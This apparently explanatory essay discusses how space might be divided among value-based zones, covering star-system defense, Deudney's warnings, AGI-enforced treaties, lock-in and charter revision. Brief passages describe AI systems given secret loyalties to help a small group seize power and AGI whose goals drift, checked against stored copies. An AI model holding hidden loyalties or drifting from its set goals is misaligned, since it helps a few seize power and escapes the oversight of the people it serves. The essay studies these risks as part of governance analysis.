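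Forethought's *Better Futures* summarizes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The group could build systems that are loyal to one leader instead of an institution, give systems secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself. The suggested defenses include buying military AI from several suppliers and having several branches of government oversee it. A framework authority could use the same methods. It could also have no forces of its own and rely on the zones to act together against an aggressor, but each zone would be tempted to leave the fighting to the others.

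### Whether defense beats attack between stars

Zones could do without a strong authority if attacks on one another had no chance of succeeding. Political scientists call a situation defense-dominant when holding territory takes much less effort and far fewer resources than conquering it. William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that space settlement could make this condition permanent, so that whoever first received a star system could keep it indefinitely.

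MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are defense-dominant, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move resources across many light-years, probably where the defender could see them. It would know only where the defender's assets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. The defender could also surround its system with dust, which would hit a ship traveling near the speed of light with the force of a nuclear explosion. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

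Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, examined a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart, after both sides had reached the limits of technology. Attackers could combine the light of many stars into a laser beam of about 10³⁵ watts. It would arrive without warning and deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attackers would have to aim it using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, because their orbits are predictable, but it would almost always miss habitats that changed course at random.

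Projectiles launched at nearly the speed of light could steer toward a moving habitat. But defenders could see them coming and would only need to push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would have to brake before arriving, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

These advantages shrink as the two sides get closer. The table shows how old an attacker's information is when a beam arrives, and how much warning defenders get if they see a projectile launched.

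| Distance | Age of information | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years (neighboring stars) | 8 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 50,000 light-years (half the width of the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Millidge therefore thinks that defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between neighboring stars. This weakens MacAskill's case where it may matter most, because groups that divided a single galaxy would be neighbors.

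Defense would also require large sacrifices. Millidge's defenders take their stars apart for fuel and scatter into billions of mobile habitats. Scattering would slow down minds that need dense computers. Some groups could not scatter at all, because they value something that stays in one place. Examples include a religion with a holy city on Earth and people who want ordinary lives on planets, as in the inner shells of *Stratified Utopia*. These groups would have to rely on other groups' restraint or on shielding, which Millidge thinks might take more matter than the Sun contains.

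Millidge calls intergalactic war irrational because an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, but he makes an exception for attackers with ideological motives. A division by values could include many of these attackers, including people who want to stop torture in a neighboring zone. In *War in space*, a popular account of Millidge's analysis, Wiblin replies that such people might get the same result with far fewer resources by negotiating or trading. If they could not, strong defenses would prevent the war but also protect the torturers, and no framework authority could enforce a common minimum in their zone.

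Millidge says he is not a physicist and may have some details wrong. His analysis assumes no major departure from known physics and leaves out espionage and propaganda. Stone, who has written about the risks of interstellar travel, worries about dangers that spread by themselves or have unlimited range. If one zone could start a chain reaction that destroyed everything in its path, distance would only delay the damage. Fear of retaliation might still prevent deliberate attacks. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that no attacker could be certain of success, because distant habitats or ships already in transit might survive.

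### Deudney's warning about the solar system

Deudney (2020), in *Dark Skies*, argues that expanding into space threatens human survival. Fenwick (2022) explains in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* that Deudney focuses mainly on the solar system because he seems to think reaching other stars is infeasible on any relevant timescale. Deudney expects colonies on Mars and in space stations to be impossible to govern together. The settlers' bodies and values would diverge as they adapted to different conditions. Settlers could steer asteroids toward Earth, which is an easy target because of its strong gravity. Fear of such attacks could also help a totalitarian government take over the Earth. Deudney therefore argues that people should stay on Earth for at least several centuries.

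The Space Review objects that asteroids are far inferior to nuclear bombs as weapons, and that Deudney does not compare the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth. Fenwick adds that keeping everyone on Earth would require coercion, which is a serious problem for someone who fears tyranny. He also notes that Deudney says little about how AI would affect his argument.

AI might strengthen the argument at close range. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favors attackers in biology and against critical infrastructure, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness but defenders must fix them all. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* likewise argues that new military technology is now giving attackers the advantage in space. These claims are compatible with Millidge's because they concern much shorter distances. A division might therefore be hardest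 to keep at the beginning, while every group still lives around the same star.

### What cosmic expansion would separate

The expansion of space limits how many galaxies people can reach from Earth, and it will eventually make war between very distant zones impossible. But on the standard cosmological model, the nearest groups of galaxies outside our own will stay within reach for more than 100 billion years. Gravity holds each group together, so expansion will not separate galaxies in the same group, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, the two in Millidge's example.

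The founders of a partition could assign the most hostile groups to regions that will lose contact soonest. But cosmic expansion also ends the right of exit between those regions. Someone born in a cruel zone after contact was lost could never leave for another region, and nobody outside could send help. Any rule meant to protect her would have to be enforceable from inside the zone.

### Treaties that AI enforces

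Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, would make extremely stable institutions possible. People have always had to pass on their intentions through speech and writing, which lose much of the detail, but AGI would let them preserve whole minds.

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AGI to make a constitution last. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and would build its military and police robots to obey the same rules. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working version learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that the working version still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison to ask him what the US Constitution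 means.

Two zones could make a binding treaty in a similar way. Suppose North and South agreed to build all their armed machines to obey the treaty, and each could inspect the other's. In the second century, South's machines would not cross the border, even if South's rulers wanted them to. Both zones would get what the present border gives them, 140 and 60 units, and North would have no reason to attack.

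This solution requires abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Developers must be able to give an AGI a precise goal and know that it will keep that goal as it learns. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change, and an AGI's values might be similar. The original copy could detect such a change only if it had been given the right goal. Each zone must also be able to read the other's AI systems well enough to rule out secret loyalties, and search the other's territory well enough to rule out a hidden army. A mistake could be disastrous, because the faulty system would control the weapons on both sides. The ability to make binding promises would also let a zone make binding threats, which would make extortion more effective.

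### How an unjust division could become permanent

An institution that starts out imperfect can still achieve lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for 10 years and use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they have a 12% chance of still being in charge after 20 periods, or about 10 million years, and the chance keeps falling toward zero. If they instead halve that risk in every new period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

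The calculation is the same whether or not their rule is fair. Finnveden and his co-authors stress that stable institutions could pursue a wide variety of values. With AGI, the princes at Augsburg might have denied Calvinists a lawful territory forever. A treaty could similarly preserve a division that favored whoever was richest when it began, or one that gave digital minds nothing. MacAskill expects a future dictator to design subjects who approve of him, so the victims might not object.

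### The race before any agreement

If first owners can hold territory indefinitely, everyone has a reason to claim it before there is a treaty. *Better Futures* points out that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured most of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock other countries out of space, since SpaceX might give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity.

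The excluded countries might have little influence. Stone doubts that a superpower could credibly threaten nuclear war to get half the galaxy, because its leaders would be threatening to destroy their own country. But the excluded countries might act earlier, before they had fallen so far behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. That state's rivals would be in North's position, and might expect their chance of winning to fall almost to zero within a few years.

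MacAskill therefore recommends agreeing on limits before anyone can reach these resources. For example, governments could agree that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the reachable galaxies this century. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested new space laws that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Governments would give up almost nothing now by accepting such limits, and the limits would slow the shift in power, giving rivals less reason to strike first. The main difficulty is that the country in the lead has the least reason to accept them, unless it fears losing its lead.

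### Whether a charter should allow revision

A zone's values can drift even if nobody crosses its border, just as many kibbutzim survived but gave up equal pay. Drift can also undo a bargain between zones. People who want ordinary lives might accept a single galaxy, but their descendants might adopt linear views and want thousands.

Technology could also stop values from changing. Rulers might live indefinitely, parents might choose their children's values, and a believer might alter her mind so that no evidence could change her beliefs. MacAskill worries that this would remove a source of moral progress, if progress depends on new generations thinking differently from their parents. People in a zone that fixed its values too early might never find out what they would value after ideal reflection.

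Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill also favors expiry dates for new laws and institutions, especially those governing space resources and AI rights, where he thinks nobody yet knows the right answer. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and put those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill admits that groups might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

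Expiry dates would also bring back the commitment problem. If North expected to be weak when the charter expired, it would have a reason to attack beforehand. A charter could reduce this danger by fixing each zone's votes, so that growth brought no extra influence. It could also require the consent of every affected zone to move a border. Other rules, such as those on who counts as a person and when someone is free to leave, could be easier to amend, because mistakes in them harm people who may have no other protection.

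But if borders were this hard to move, an unfair first division would be almost impossible to correct. Founders could limit the damage by assigning the distant galaxies later, as the critic of *AI 2040* proposed. Until then, someone would have to stop every zone from taking the undivided galaxies, and the zones would have to trust that guard not to keep them for itself.
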